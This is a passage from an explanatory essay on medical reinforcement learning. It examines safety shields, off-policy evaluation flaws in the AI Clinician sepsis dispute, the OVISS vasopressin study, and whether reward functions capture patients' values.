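A program could make its mistakes on simulated patients and treat real ones only after it had learned to stay within safety limits. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether safety learned this way carries over to new patients. They trained eight constrained algorithms in a diabetes simulator, using one virtual patient for each type of diabetes and age group, then tested the resulting policies on other virtual patients who absorbed and responded to insulin differently.

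The main measure was the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Seven of the eight algorithms scored 8 to 13 percentage points lower on new patients than in training. The one that did best in training fell from 89% to 78%. The eighth kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time even on its training patients. None of the eight met the training target of above 80% on the new patients.

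This was a severe test because the algorithms trained on single days and then had to manage seven days in a row. Training on a greater variety of patients would probably have helped. But the new patients came from the same simulator and differed only in its parameter values. Real patients may also differ in ways its equations don't capture, so the drop could be larger in practice.

### Shields

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each action the learner proposes and overrides any that would break a safety rule, much like the human who blocks steps into the lava. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) showed how to build one automatically from formally stated rules. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works, so a hospital could in principle use one with a program that nobody understands.

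Shielding needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, a requirement that *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes as unavoidable. According to the paper, the original method guaranteed a correct shield that interfered as little as possible, but only under quite restrictive assumptions.

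Kwon and colleagues tried two kinds of shield on their diabetes policies. The one that applied fixed thresholds often made glucose control worse. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which drove glucose up again.

The other predicted the patient's glucose after each candidate action and steered the program away from actions likely to push glucose out of range. In patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, this raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the stronger algorithms. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and in patients without a pump, some algorithms produced more variable glucose than before.

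Even the better shield made dangerous actions less likely but did not rule them out. Kwon and colleagues also switched off its forecasts when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there caused unnecessary corrections. Part of that range is too low by their own clinical limit of 70. They warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

Safety limits are easier to set for diabetes than for sepsis, because doctors agree on what counts as dangerously low glucose. Nobody has a comparable list of unsafe vasopressor doses for each state of sepsis. A shield could block extreme doses, but within the disputed range it would have to rely on the knowledge that the program is supposed to discover. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that constraints can prevent a program from learning which action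 is safest. If doctors were wrong to delay vasopressors, for example, a shield based on their practice would stop the program from learning to give them earlier.

### Learning after approval

Engineers justify the use of a dangerous machine with a *safety case*, an argument supported by evidence that the machine is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Bragg and Habli explain that a safety case depends on predictions about how the machine will behave and must be revisited if those predictions stop being true. If a program keeps learning, they would therefore require evidence that no change it makes to itself introduces a new hazard. They would also require evidence that it can safely switch to a limited fail-safe mode when it can't change safely.

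Evidence of this kind takes a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that a policy causes serious harm in fewer than one patient in 1,000, a hospital would need to treat about 3,000 patients with it and see no serious harm. If the program revised its policy after every patient, each of them would be treated under a slightly different policy, and the version used on the next patient would have almost no record of its own.

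A learning program can also distort the data it learns from. Challen and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients. Doctors then give them palliative care instead of trying to cure them, the patients die, and the system becomes more confident in its prediction.

Locking the program avoids these problems but creates others. Challen and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney injury that raised more and more false alarms as the condition became less common. A locked program could also keep recommending a drug after regulators had withdrawn it.

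One compromise is to update the program in separate versions. Each version stays fixed while it treats patients, and developers retrain and retest the program before releasing the next. Zhao recommends monitoring the program's actions, its outcomes and how often clinicians override it, and responding to any substantial drift with a review, a return to an earlier version or a new prospective evaluation. How much retesting an update needs is partly for regulators to decide. With separate versions, the policy that treats patients is the one that was tested, but the program learns more slowly. If the fixed versions don't explore, each new one has to learn from records of treatments that doctors thought best or earlier versions rated highest.

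## The limits of learning treatment from hospital records

Hospital records show what happened to patients under the treatment their doctors chose. To judge a new policy, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same patients under different treatment. The second premise of the case against full autonomy is that researchers can't infer this from the records reliably enough to certify a policy before it treats anyone.

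### Sicker patients get more treatment

Severely ill patients with sepsis may receive fluids earlier than healthier patients and still be more likely to die. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that an analysis that ignores severity could link early fluids to worse outcomes. Statisticians call it *confounding* when a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, here the severity of illness, makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

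Suppose 200 patients have similar recorded measurements, so the program puts them all in the same state. Half look worse at the bedside, perhaps because their skin is cold and mottled, but nobody records this. Doctors give a vasopressor to 80 of the patients who look worse and to 20 of the others.

| Patients | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Look worse | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
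| Look better | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

In this invented example, the drug lowers mortality by a fifth in both groups. But the program can learn only from the bottom row, where patients on the drug die much more often, so it would withhold a drug that saves lives.

The AI Clinician's 48 variables include many signs of severity, which should remove part of this bias, but how much remains is unknown. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains that no statistical test can show whether the data include every confounder, so clinicians have to judge that from their knowledge of the disease. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote this paper, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician did. The paper's experiments use a similar sepsis policy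 trained on the same Boston database.

A program can also lose information that the database does contain. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 states and trained a policy. They repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the sorting. On average, the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatment choices. When they used 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Picking at random from the 25 actions would have produced 4% agreement. The patients and the learning method stayed the same, so these differences came from how the software happened to group the patients, not from evidence about treatment.

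### Treatments that doctors rarely gave

The policies in the 2018 experiments tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The program had no comparable patients whom doctors had left untreated, so it rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment with almost no evidence of how minimal treatment would turn out.

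A few lucky cases can also mislead a program. Suppose doctors gave each of ten rare treatments to five patients, and every treatment had a true mortality of 20%. The chance that all five patients on a given treatment survived is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one of the ten treatments had no deaths is about 98%. A program that picks the treatment with the best record would therefore almost certainly pick one with no recorded deaths, even though it is no better than the rest.

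The AI Clinician was restricted to fairly common actions, which reduced this danger. Gottesman and colleagues recommend such limits, but the limits also prevent a program from discovering a better treatment that no doctor has tried. It can only identify the best of the decisions doctors already make.

Giving a program too few treatments to choose from causes other errors. The 2018 team trained one program that could only decide whether to put patients on a ventilator, and it recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

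### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The AI Clinician's scores came from off-policy evaluation. A common method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy:

V̂ = (1/N) × (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N)

Here N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the return for patient n, and wₙ is that patient's weight. The weight is a product over all the decisions in the patient's history:

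wₙ = ∏ₜ [π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)]

The ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received in that state, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it. If doctors chose a dose half the time and the new policy always chooses it, the ratio is 2, so each patient who received the dose also stands in for one who didn't. If the new policy would never choose the dose, the ratio is 0 and the patient's whole history is left out of the estimate.

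If doctors choose the recommended action half the time and each patient's history has ten decisions, the chance that a history matches the new policy throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 17 of the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions would match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the rest would have a weight of zero.

If all 17 patients survived, the estimated value, ignoring discounting, would be 1,024 × 17 × 100 / 17,083, or about 102, which is above the maximum possible value of 100. One death among the 17 would lower the estimate by 12 points. The AI Clinician's reported advantage over doctors was 27.6 points, so two or three deaths would erase an advantage of that size in this example.

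Longer histories are less likely to match. The average history in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 steps, according to Komorowski and colleagues. With 14 decisions, only about one of the 17,083 histories would match.

The AI Clinician's developers used a variant called *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but biases it in small samples, and one death among 17 equally weighted patients still changes it by 12 points. They also had the policy take its recommended action only 99% of the time during the evaluation, so that a disagreement with the doctors would not reduce a history's weight to zero. A single disagreement would still cut the weight by a factor of about 2,400 if doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended dose and the one they gave.

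Gottesman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero and so counted toward the result. Those 25 had also spent less time in intensive care, an average of 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full treatment of only 167 patients. Sepsis is particularly hard because the only reward is for survival, at the end. In diabetes, a program can receive a reward for each glucose reading, which makes individual decisions easier to assess.

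Under one of the weighted methods, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy. Only patients whom doctors had given neither matched that policy, and these patients were at lower risk to begin with.

A simpler test plots mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the program would have recommended. The plot is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the doses agree. This does not show that the program is right, because Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large differences go with high mortality whatever the program recommends.

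The AI Clinician's developers also published plots of this kind. In their 2019 reply to critics, they acknowledged that the plots used each patient's average difference, so a litre too much fluid followed by a litre too little counted as perfect agreement. Their new plots added up the differences without letting them cancel, but this does not remove the confounding.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

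That reply was mainly to Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They had noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the AI Clinician's 500 models. They doubted that withholding treatment from patients with sepsis could be better, and suspected the method of evaluation. They thought a program could score well by choosing different treatments from the doctors in the hardest cases, because the deaths in those cases would then lower the doctors' score but hardly affect the program's.

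Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for giving no drugs came only from the healthiest patients, so it should not be compared with the other two. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. If a bias towards untreated patients had produced its results, they argued, it would mostly have recommended no treatment.

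This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician had simply learned to withhold drugs, but it doesn't show that the system's score was accurate. The developers agreed that little can be inferred about a policy where it differs from what doctors did, and that their estimates and confidence intervals might be biased. The same evaluation method had also ranked an obviously dangerous policy above real doctors.

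Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the program, using 5,366 patients from the Boston database who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. They published the record of one patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period while the rebuilt program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proved nothing. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, probably for reasons outside the data. If so, the case is an example of confounding, because the reasons that guided treatment are missing from the records used to train the program.

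Later trials indirectly test the AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor. In 2019 its developers could cite a small trial that favoured restricting fluids and another in which early vasopressors brought shock under control more often. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes two more recent trials. In one, restricting fluids in intensive care did not lower mortality. In the other, patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors died about as often as those who received more fluid, and the researchers stopped the trial early because a benefit had become unlikely.

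An advantage of 27.6 points corresponds to about 14 more survivors per 100 patients, ignoring discounting. These trials showed no benefit close to that size. However, they gave everyone in a group the same general strategy, whereas the AI Clinician adjusts doses to each patient. Participants had also received substantial amounts of fluid before they enrolled. The trials therefore don't refute the AI Clinician, but they make its estimated advantage harder to believe.

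### Four hazardous decisions

Some doses are clearly dangerous even when the best dose is unknown. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested how often the AI Clinician would recommend such doses. The team, which again included some of the program's developers, defined four hazards using expert opinion and published research. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

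| Hazard | Definition | How often clinicians did this when the situation arose |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour, with mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Too much vasopressor | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min, with mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Fluid withheld | No fluid, with mean arterial pressure at most 55 mmHg and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
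| Too much fluid | More than 240 mL per hour, with mean arterial pressure at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 litres already accumulated | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

In three of the four situations, the AI Clinician recommended the hazardous action significantly less often than clinicians took it. For withheld fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 984,269 data points, clinicians made a hazardous decision 21,489 times and the AI Clinician recommended one 20,079 times, about 7% fewer.

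Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, in addition to the reward for survival. They had found by trial and error that 30 points was enough to change its behaviour. The retrained program recommended 18,929 hazardous actions, 12% fewer than clinicians took. It also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, which might correct low blood pressure that the original program would have left untreated.

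Some of the clinicians' decisions classed as hazardous may have been correct, which makes the comparison with them less informative. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high in a patient with bleeding around the brain, or tolerate low pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well. Low pressure went untreated more often in patients with less organ failure, which is consistent with doctors choosing to tolerate it. Some dying patients probably also remained in the data, although the team tried to exclude them.

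The penalty also did not prohibit any decisions. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a blog post by two members of the team, explains that the original program had no fixed rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The retrained program had none either, and it still made almost 19,000 hazardous recommendations. A shield could have blocked them, but it would also have blocked the justified exceptions.

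Festor and colleagues concluded that the penalties had improved safety without substantially reducing performance, but their evidence on performance is weak. Off-policy evaluation gave a value of 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring discounting, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. A value of 0 would mean that half died, whereas mortality in the AI Clinician's records was 22.5%. The counts of hazardous decisions do not have this problem because they require no estimate of what would have happened to the patients.

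### Cutting records into time steps

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the AI Clinician's four-hour time steps. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. If the average pressure over those four hours looks normal, the program may learn that vasopressors are a good treatment for normal blood pressure.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of such time steps. They first examined glucose readings that came before a change in the insulin rate in real intensive-care patients. To keep a program from using readings taken after a dose, researchers may pair the treatment in each step with the measurements from the step before. This can reverse cause and effect. For example, if a patient's glucose rises at one o'clock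 and a nurse increases the insulin at two, a step from noon to four pairs the increase with the morning's normal glucose. The nurse then appears to have responded to a normal reading, and the high reading appears to result from the extra insulin. This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs of readings and insulin changes, and the share rose with longer steps.

Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients who had type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator they used in place of animal studies. A trained program acted as a competent clinician and made decisions at irregular intervals, producing a set of artificial treatment records. The team trained three offline learning algorithms on these records and on versions divided into steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours, then had each resulting policy treat the virtual patients.

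All the policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose records they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Off-policy evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved when it used the two-hour or four-hour versions of the records, but it was fairly accurate when it used the original records.

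This comparison required a simulator, because researchers who have only hospital records can't find out how a policy would really have performed. The results may not apply equally to sepsis, because intervals in the simulation were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues also warn that their virtual patients had fewer measurements than real ones, which may have made the loss of information more damaging.

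To avoid this fault, Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions and using a *semi-Markov decision process*, a version of the usual model in which the time between decisions can vary. Such methods already exist, but 43 of the 50 medical studies in their review used records cut into regular time steps.

### What conservative methods can't repair

Two of the three algorithms in the simulated trial, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, were designed to learn from fixed records. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of actions that are poorly represented in the data. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value only of actions that appear in the data.

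In a simplified version of the conservative approach, a program subtracts 40/√n from each treatment's estimated value, where n is the number of patients who received it. A treatment with an estimated value of 60 from four patients would score 60 − 20, or 40. One with an estimated value of 52 from 400 patients would score 52 − 2, or 50, so the program would choose it. The subtraction helps protect against choosing a rare treatment just because the few patients who received it happened to do well.

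Subtracting for uncertainty doesn't protect against confounding. In the vasopressor example, the drug appeared to raise mortality from 20% to 34% because the database omitted how ill patients looked. With 20,000 patients instead of 200, the percentages would still be 20% and 34%, but the subtraction would be much smaller, so the program would discount the wrong conclusion less. Zhao notes more generally that these algorithms reduce guesswork beyond the data but can't recover a causal effect that the data don't identify. They also can't repair badly processed records, since both algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician after training on four-hour steps.

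Another cautious approach is to keep the program close to current treatment. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, did this for patients with COVID-19 on ventilators. Their restricted policies could change the air pressure or the oxygen concentration by only one level at a time. This prevents sudden changes, but a series of small steps can still lead to the wrong setting.

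Their study also shows that a policy's good score can depend on how researchers define the reward. From 1,118 intensive-care admissions, they trained 69,120 models and derived 138,240 policies, of which 17,182 scored well. They then rescored those policies on the same patient records, changing only how much the reward depended on short-term breathing measurements and how much on outcomes such as survival. Under the new scoring, 44% of them performed poorly.

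### Other hospitals and later years

A policy that suits one hospital may fail at another, or even at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change, as Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019. The AI Clinician learned from records that end in 2012, which reflect how well vasopressors worked alongside the other care patients received at the time.

Differences in record-keeping can matter as much as differences in treatment. When the AI Clinician's developers prepared the second American database, they found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for prescriptions of norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. Many hospitals had recorded prescriptions but not the rate of the infusion pumps, so the developers excluded those hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues defended the exclusion as the most reliable option. As a result, the program has been tested only on hospitals with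 good records, and a hospital with poor records could give it the wrong dose history.

Like many researchers, the AI Clinician's developers first tested their models on randomly chosen admissions from the database they had used for training. Zhao points out that a random split hides differences between hospitals and changes over time, because both parts of the data contain the same hospitals and years. He recommends separating training and test data by hospital and by date.

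A new policy can also itself lead patients into conditions that were rare in the records, for example by giving less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. The more a policy departs from past practice, the less researchers can learn about it by testing it on past patients' records.

### The timing of vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent study, avoids some of these problems. It addresses only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. A program that decides when to start one drug can differ from doctors' decisions in far fewer ways than one that chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. OVISS also covers many more hospitals, with 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals in four datasets.

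According to *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, the researchers trained the program on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They then tested it on data from 628 other patients in California and 10,217 elsewhere in the United States.

The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It recommended starting after a median of four hours of shock, at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, while doctors started after five hours, at 0.37 µg/kg/min. Patients whose treatment agreed with the program were less likely to die in hospital, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients would otherwise die, this ratio would correspond to a mortality of about 35%. Jason Lesnick, who summarised these figures for the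 website JournalFeed, found the study interesting but would not change his practice without better data.

The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for confounding. Patients who receive vasopressin while they need little norepinephrine are usually less ill than those who receive it later, at a high norepinephrine dose. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but unrecorded differences may remain. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) describes evidence that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels died more often. Rimawi concludes that the main influence on survival was the severity of sepsis when treatment began, not the exact timing.

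Earlier randomised trials also give reason for caution, because they found no significant reduction in deaths with vasopressin, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study. Those trials did not test this program's rule for when to start the drug, so the rule could still be better than the strategies they used. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do, although the article's headline states the benefit as fact.

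OVISS is therefore stronger evidence than the original AI Clinician study, mainly because it addresses a narrower question and tests the answer at more hospitals. It is a good reason to run a trial of earlier vasopressin, but not to let a program start the drug by itself.

### From records to trials

Zhao arranges the evidence that a medical RL policy needs into six levels. Each level depends on those below it but can't replace them.

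| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Does the model describe the clinical decision faithfully? | Clinicians and others review the states, actions and reward |
| 2. Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for confounding, missing data and rarely used actions |
| 3. Estimation | Does the policy appear to improve outcomes? | Several methods of off-policy evaluation, with their uncertainty |
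| 4. Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Tests on subgroups, other hospitals and different assumptions |
| 5. Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent trials and controlled studies with patients |
| 6. Lifecycle | Does it continue to help? | Monitoring and renewed testing after deployment |

The order matters because an error at a lower level can invalidate everything above it. For example, if an important confounder is missing, all the off-policy evaluation methods may give similar results and be wrong. Zhao therefore treats agreement between them as a useful check but not as proof.

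The published evaluations of the AI Clinician and OVISS partly reach the fourth rung, since both programs were tested on patients from other hospitals. They are weakest on the second rung, because no test can show that the records include everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Before any patient is at risk, such studies can identify promising treatments and rule out policies that have little support in the data, so Zhao doesn't regard them as failed clinical trials.

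Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on past records, two used simulations, and only three tested their policy prospectively on people, including one that tried supervised insulin dosing. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, which appeared in May 2026, still describes most of the evidence on RL and related methods for managing fluids in sepsis as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

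A randomised trial would remove the main difficulty, because chance, rather than severity, would decide which patients received the program's recommendations. It would need only about 2,900 patients, a fifth of the number whose records OVISS used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, the size of effect that OVISS suggests. Premise 2 is therefore right about records, but it doesn't show that better evidence can't be obtained.

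## Whether a reward function can express what patients value

Premise 3 of the case against full autonomy is that the reward function does not capture what patients value. The reward may measure a poor proxy for the intended outcome, omit something that the program then sacrifices, or accurately measure a goal that the patient doesn't share. A randomised trial can show that a program's policy lowers mortality, but not that each patient wanted a longer life above all else.

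### Rewards in published systems

Liu and colleagues describe three rewards that researchers have used in intensive care. The fourth reward in the table comes from Roggeveen and colleagues.

| Decision | What earned or lost reward | What the reward left out |
|---|---|---|
| Target blood glucose in sepsis | +100 for survival to 90 days, −100 for death | The condition of the survivors |
| Choice of drugs | +15 for survival to hospital discharge, −15 for death | Anything that happened after discharge |
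| When to take a patient off a ventilator | A penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, and a reward for stopping if vital signs and laboratory results were then steady and normal | Long-term survival |
| Ventilator settings in COVID-19 | Changes in oxygenation and carbon dioxide removal, then mortality, length of stay and discharge destination | Quality of life after discharge |

If only survival counts, a reward of 15 points works the same as one of 100, because multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change how the treatments rank. The size matters when the program has a second aim, as the drug-choice program did. It also had to stay close to doctors' prescriptions, so the size of the survival reward helped determine how far it would depart from them.

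Roggeveen and colleagues mainly aimed to improve quality of life. Researchers usually measure this in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The team had too little information about patients after discharge, so they used length of stay in intensive care as a proxy. But a patient may leave early because she has recovered, because staff need the bed, or because she has died. The reward also included mortality and discharge destination, which removes some of these errors. Still, two patients who went home after the same length of stay would score alike even if one could no longer climb the stairs.

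Zhao gives another example of a poor proxy. A program rewarded when patients take their prescribed drugs will be rewarded even if the drugs are useless.

A reward can also measure the right thing but omit something else that matters. Zhao points out that a policy can exploit such omissions while remaining mathematically optimal. For example, high doses of vasopressors can cut off the blood supply to fingers and toes. If the reward counts only survival to 90 days, a program will select a treatment that slightly raises the chance of survival, however many amputations it causes. The AI Clinician did recommend more vasopressor than doctors gave, but that alone is not evidence that it would have caused such injuries.

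Developers could add a penalty for amputations, but they would then have to decide how many points a finger is worth.

### An example with one unknown number

Suppose a patient can have treatment A or treatment B, with these results for every 100 similar patients:

| Treatment | Die | Survive with severe disability | Survive without severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 26 | 10 | 64 |

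A saves six more lives, but B leaves 14 more people alive without severe disability. A simple reward that accounts for both outcomes is:

reward = survival − w × disability

Here w is the weight given to severe disability. If w is 0, only survival counts. If w is 1, life with severe disability is no better than death. The expected rewards are:

A: 0.80 − 0.30w

B: 0.74 − 0.10w

A and B are equally good when 0.06 = 0.20w, so w = 0.3. At that point, life with severe disability is worth 70% as much as life without it. A is the better choice for a patient who puts w below 0.3, and B for one who puts it above.

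The AI Clinician's reward has no term for disability. On its scale, A would score 60 (80 − 20) and B would score 48 (74 − 26), so the program would choose A for everyone.

Hospital records could in principle supply the percentages in the table, though confounding would make them hard to estimate. More records would make the percentages more precise, but they still wouldn't contain w, because no blood test or blood pressure reading shows how this patient would feel about living with a severe disability.

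Averaging patients' values of w doesn't solve the problem. Suppose w is 0.1 for half of patients and 0.6 for the other half. The average is 0.35, so a program that used it would choose B for everyone. But for the patients whose w is 0.1, A is worth 0.77 and B only 0.73. Half the patients would get the wrong treatment, even though the program had measured both outcomes correctly.

Zhao says that the weights in a combined reward reflect judgments about timing, severity and trade-offs. He recommends that researchers test different weights as a main part of their analysis. He argues that if a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, the study has found a problem with its goal, not a best policy. Many of Roggeveen and colleagues' policies did poorly under other weights, which is a warning sign of this problem. Researchers may also choose weights for technical reasons, as with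 the 30-point penalty in the retrained AI Clinician.

### McDougall's argument for value-flexible AI

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised the problem of fixed goals in *Computer knows best?* (2019), when discussing Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre trained Watson, which also searched the medical literature but was not an RL system. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival.

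McDougall starts from *shared decision-making*, which has widely replaced "doctor knows best" as the ethical ideal in Western medicine. The doctor contributes medical knowledge, and the patient contributes values and goals. Two patients with the same cancer may therefore need different treatments, because one wants to live as long as possible and the other wants to avoid more chemotherapy.

When a program ranks treatments by disease-free survival, someone has already chosen the goal of treatment before the patient has a say. The ranking doesn't show that anyone made this choice, so the doctor and patient may take the top treatment to be the medically correct one. McDougall feared that this would bring back paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's place.

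McDougall argues that the patient's values should determine the ranking, rather than come up only afterwards when she discusses the list with her doctor. In the example above, a patient who puts w at 0.6 would find A at the top of a list ranked by survival and would have to argue for B.

She therefore calls for *value-flexible* AI, which can rank treatments by the individual patient's values. This goes further than most existing work on *value-sensitive design*, which tries to build a community's shared values into technology. Her precedent is an urban planning simulation whose designers chose not to favour anyone's values in advance. People with conflicting interests could state what mattered to them and judge each proposal accordingly. A medical program that asked patients about their goals in this way could encourage shared decision-making, which many doctors neglect.

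The argument applies more strongly to autonomous RL than to Watson. McDougall thought a program that gave a single recommendation would be more worrying than one that gave a ranked list. At level 4, a program carries out a single action without showing anyone the alternatives.

### Replies to McDougall

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, underestimated how well machine learning could personalise care, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. The first objection matters little here, because a fixed goal poses the same problem whatever the technology is called.

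Di Nucci argued that software could take account of many different patients' values, and was better placed to do so than "overworked oncologists". But software that did this would be value-flexible, which is what McDougall wants. They disagree partly about whether to judge Watson as it existed or what such programs could become. In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denied that she was predicting a technological apocalypse and repeated that these systems bring both risks and opportunities.

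Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions is a better defence of Watson. If the program only supplies evidence, the doctor and patient can still decide together. He also pointed out that doctors could pressure patients by how they framed options long before computers existed. However, this defence doesn't extend to a program that acts alone, because it leaves the doctor and patient no decision to make. Di Nucci himself thought delegating decisions to a machine could be ethically problematic.

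He ended with the worry that if a value-flexible AI mixes the patient's wishes into its calculations, its advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical. This is a good reason to show the outcomes separately, because a patient who sees only that B scores 0.68 and A scores 0.62 can't tell how much of the difference comes from the medical evidence and how much from the weight on disability.

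A later chapter, *Ethics of medical AI*, by Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, comes closer to McDougall's position. They argue that by choosing disease-free survival, IBM turned a goal that doctors and patients used to dispute into the default. They also warn against choosing a goal just because a computer can measure it. Survival is easier to count than a good death, but that doesn't make it more important.

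In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) suggest testing such claims by using *value-congruence*, the extent to which patients' choices match their stated values, to estimate Watson's effect on autonomy. Researchers already use this measure to study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that explain the options. In the example where half of patients put w at 0.1 and half at 0.6, giving everyone A would match the values of 50% of patients, as would giving everyone B.

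### Inferring goals from doctors' decisions

Researchers can use *inverse RL* to infer a reward from doctors' decisions instead of choosing one by hand. The method looks for a reward that would explain those decisions. If doctors usually gave B to patients like those in the example, a program could infer that w was above 0.3, but not whether it was 0.4 or 0.9, because both lead to the same choice.

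The inference also assumes that the doctors chose well. A doctor who wrongly believed that A and B had the same survival rate would choose B even if w were only 0.01. The program would infer from this choice that the doctor cared a great deal about disability.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, say that the assumption that doctors' decisions are nearly optimal often fails in practice, because doctors differ in expertise, hospitals have their own protocols, and patients vary. Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, add that experts disagree, so the inferred reward may misrepresent the goal and lead to unsafe treatment. Using inverse RL to improve on doctors also involves a tension, because the more room their decisions leave for improvement, the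 less reliably those decisions indicate the right goal.

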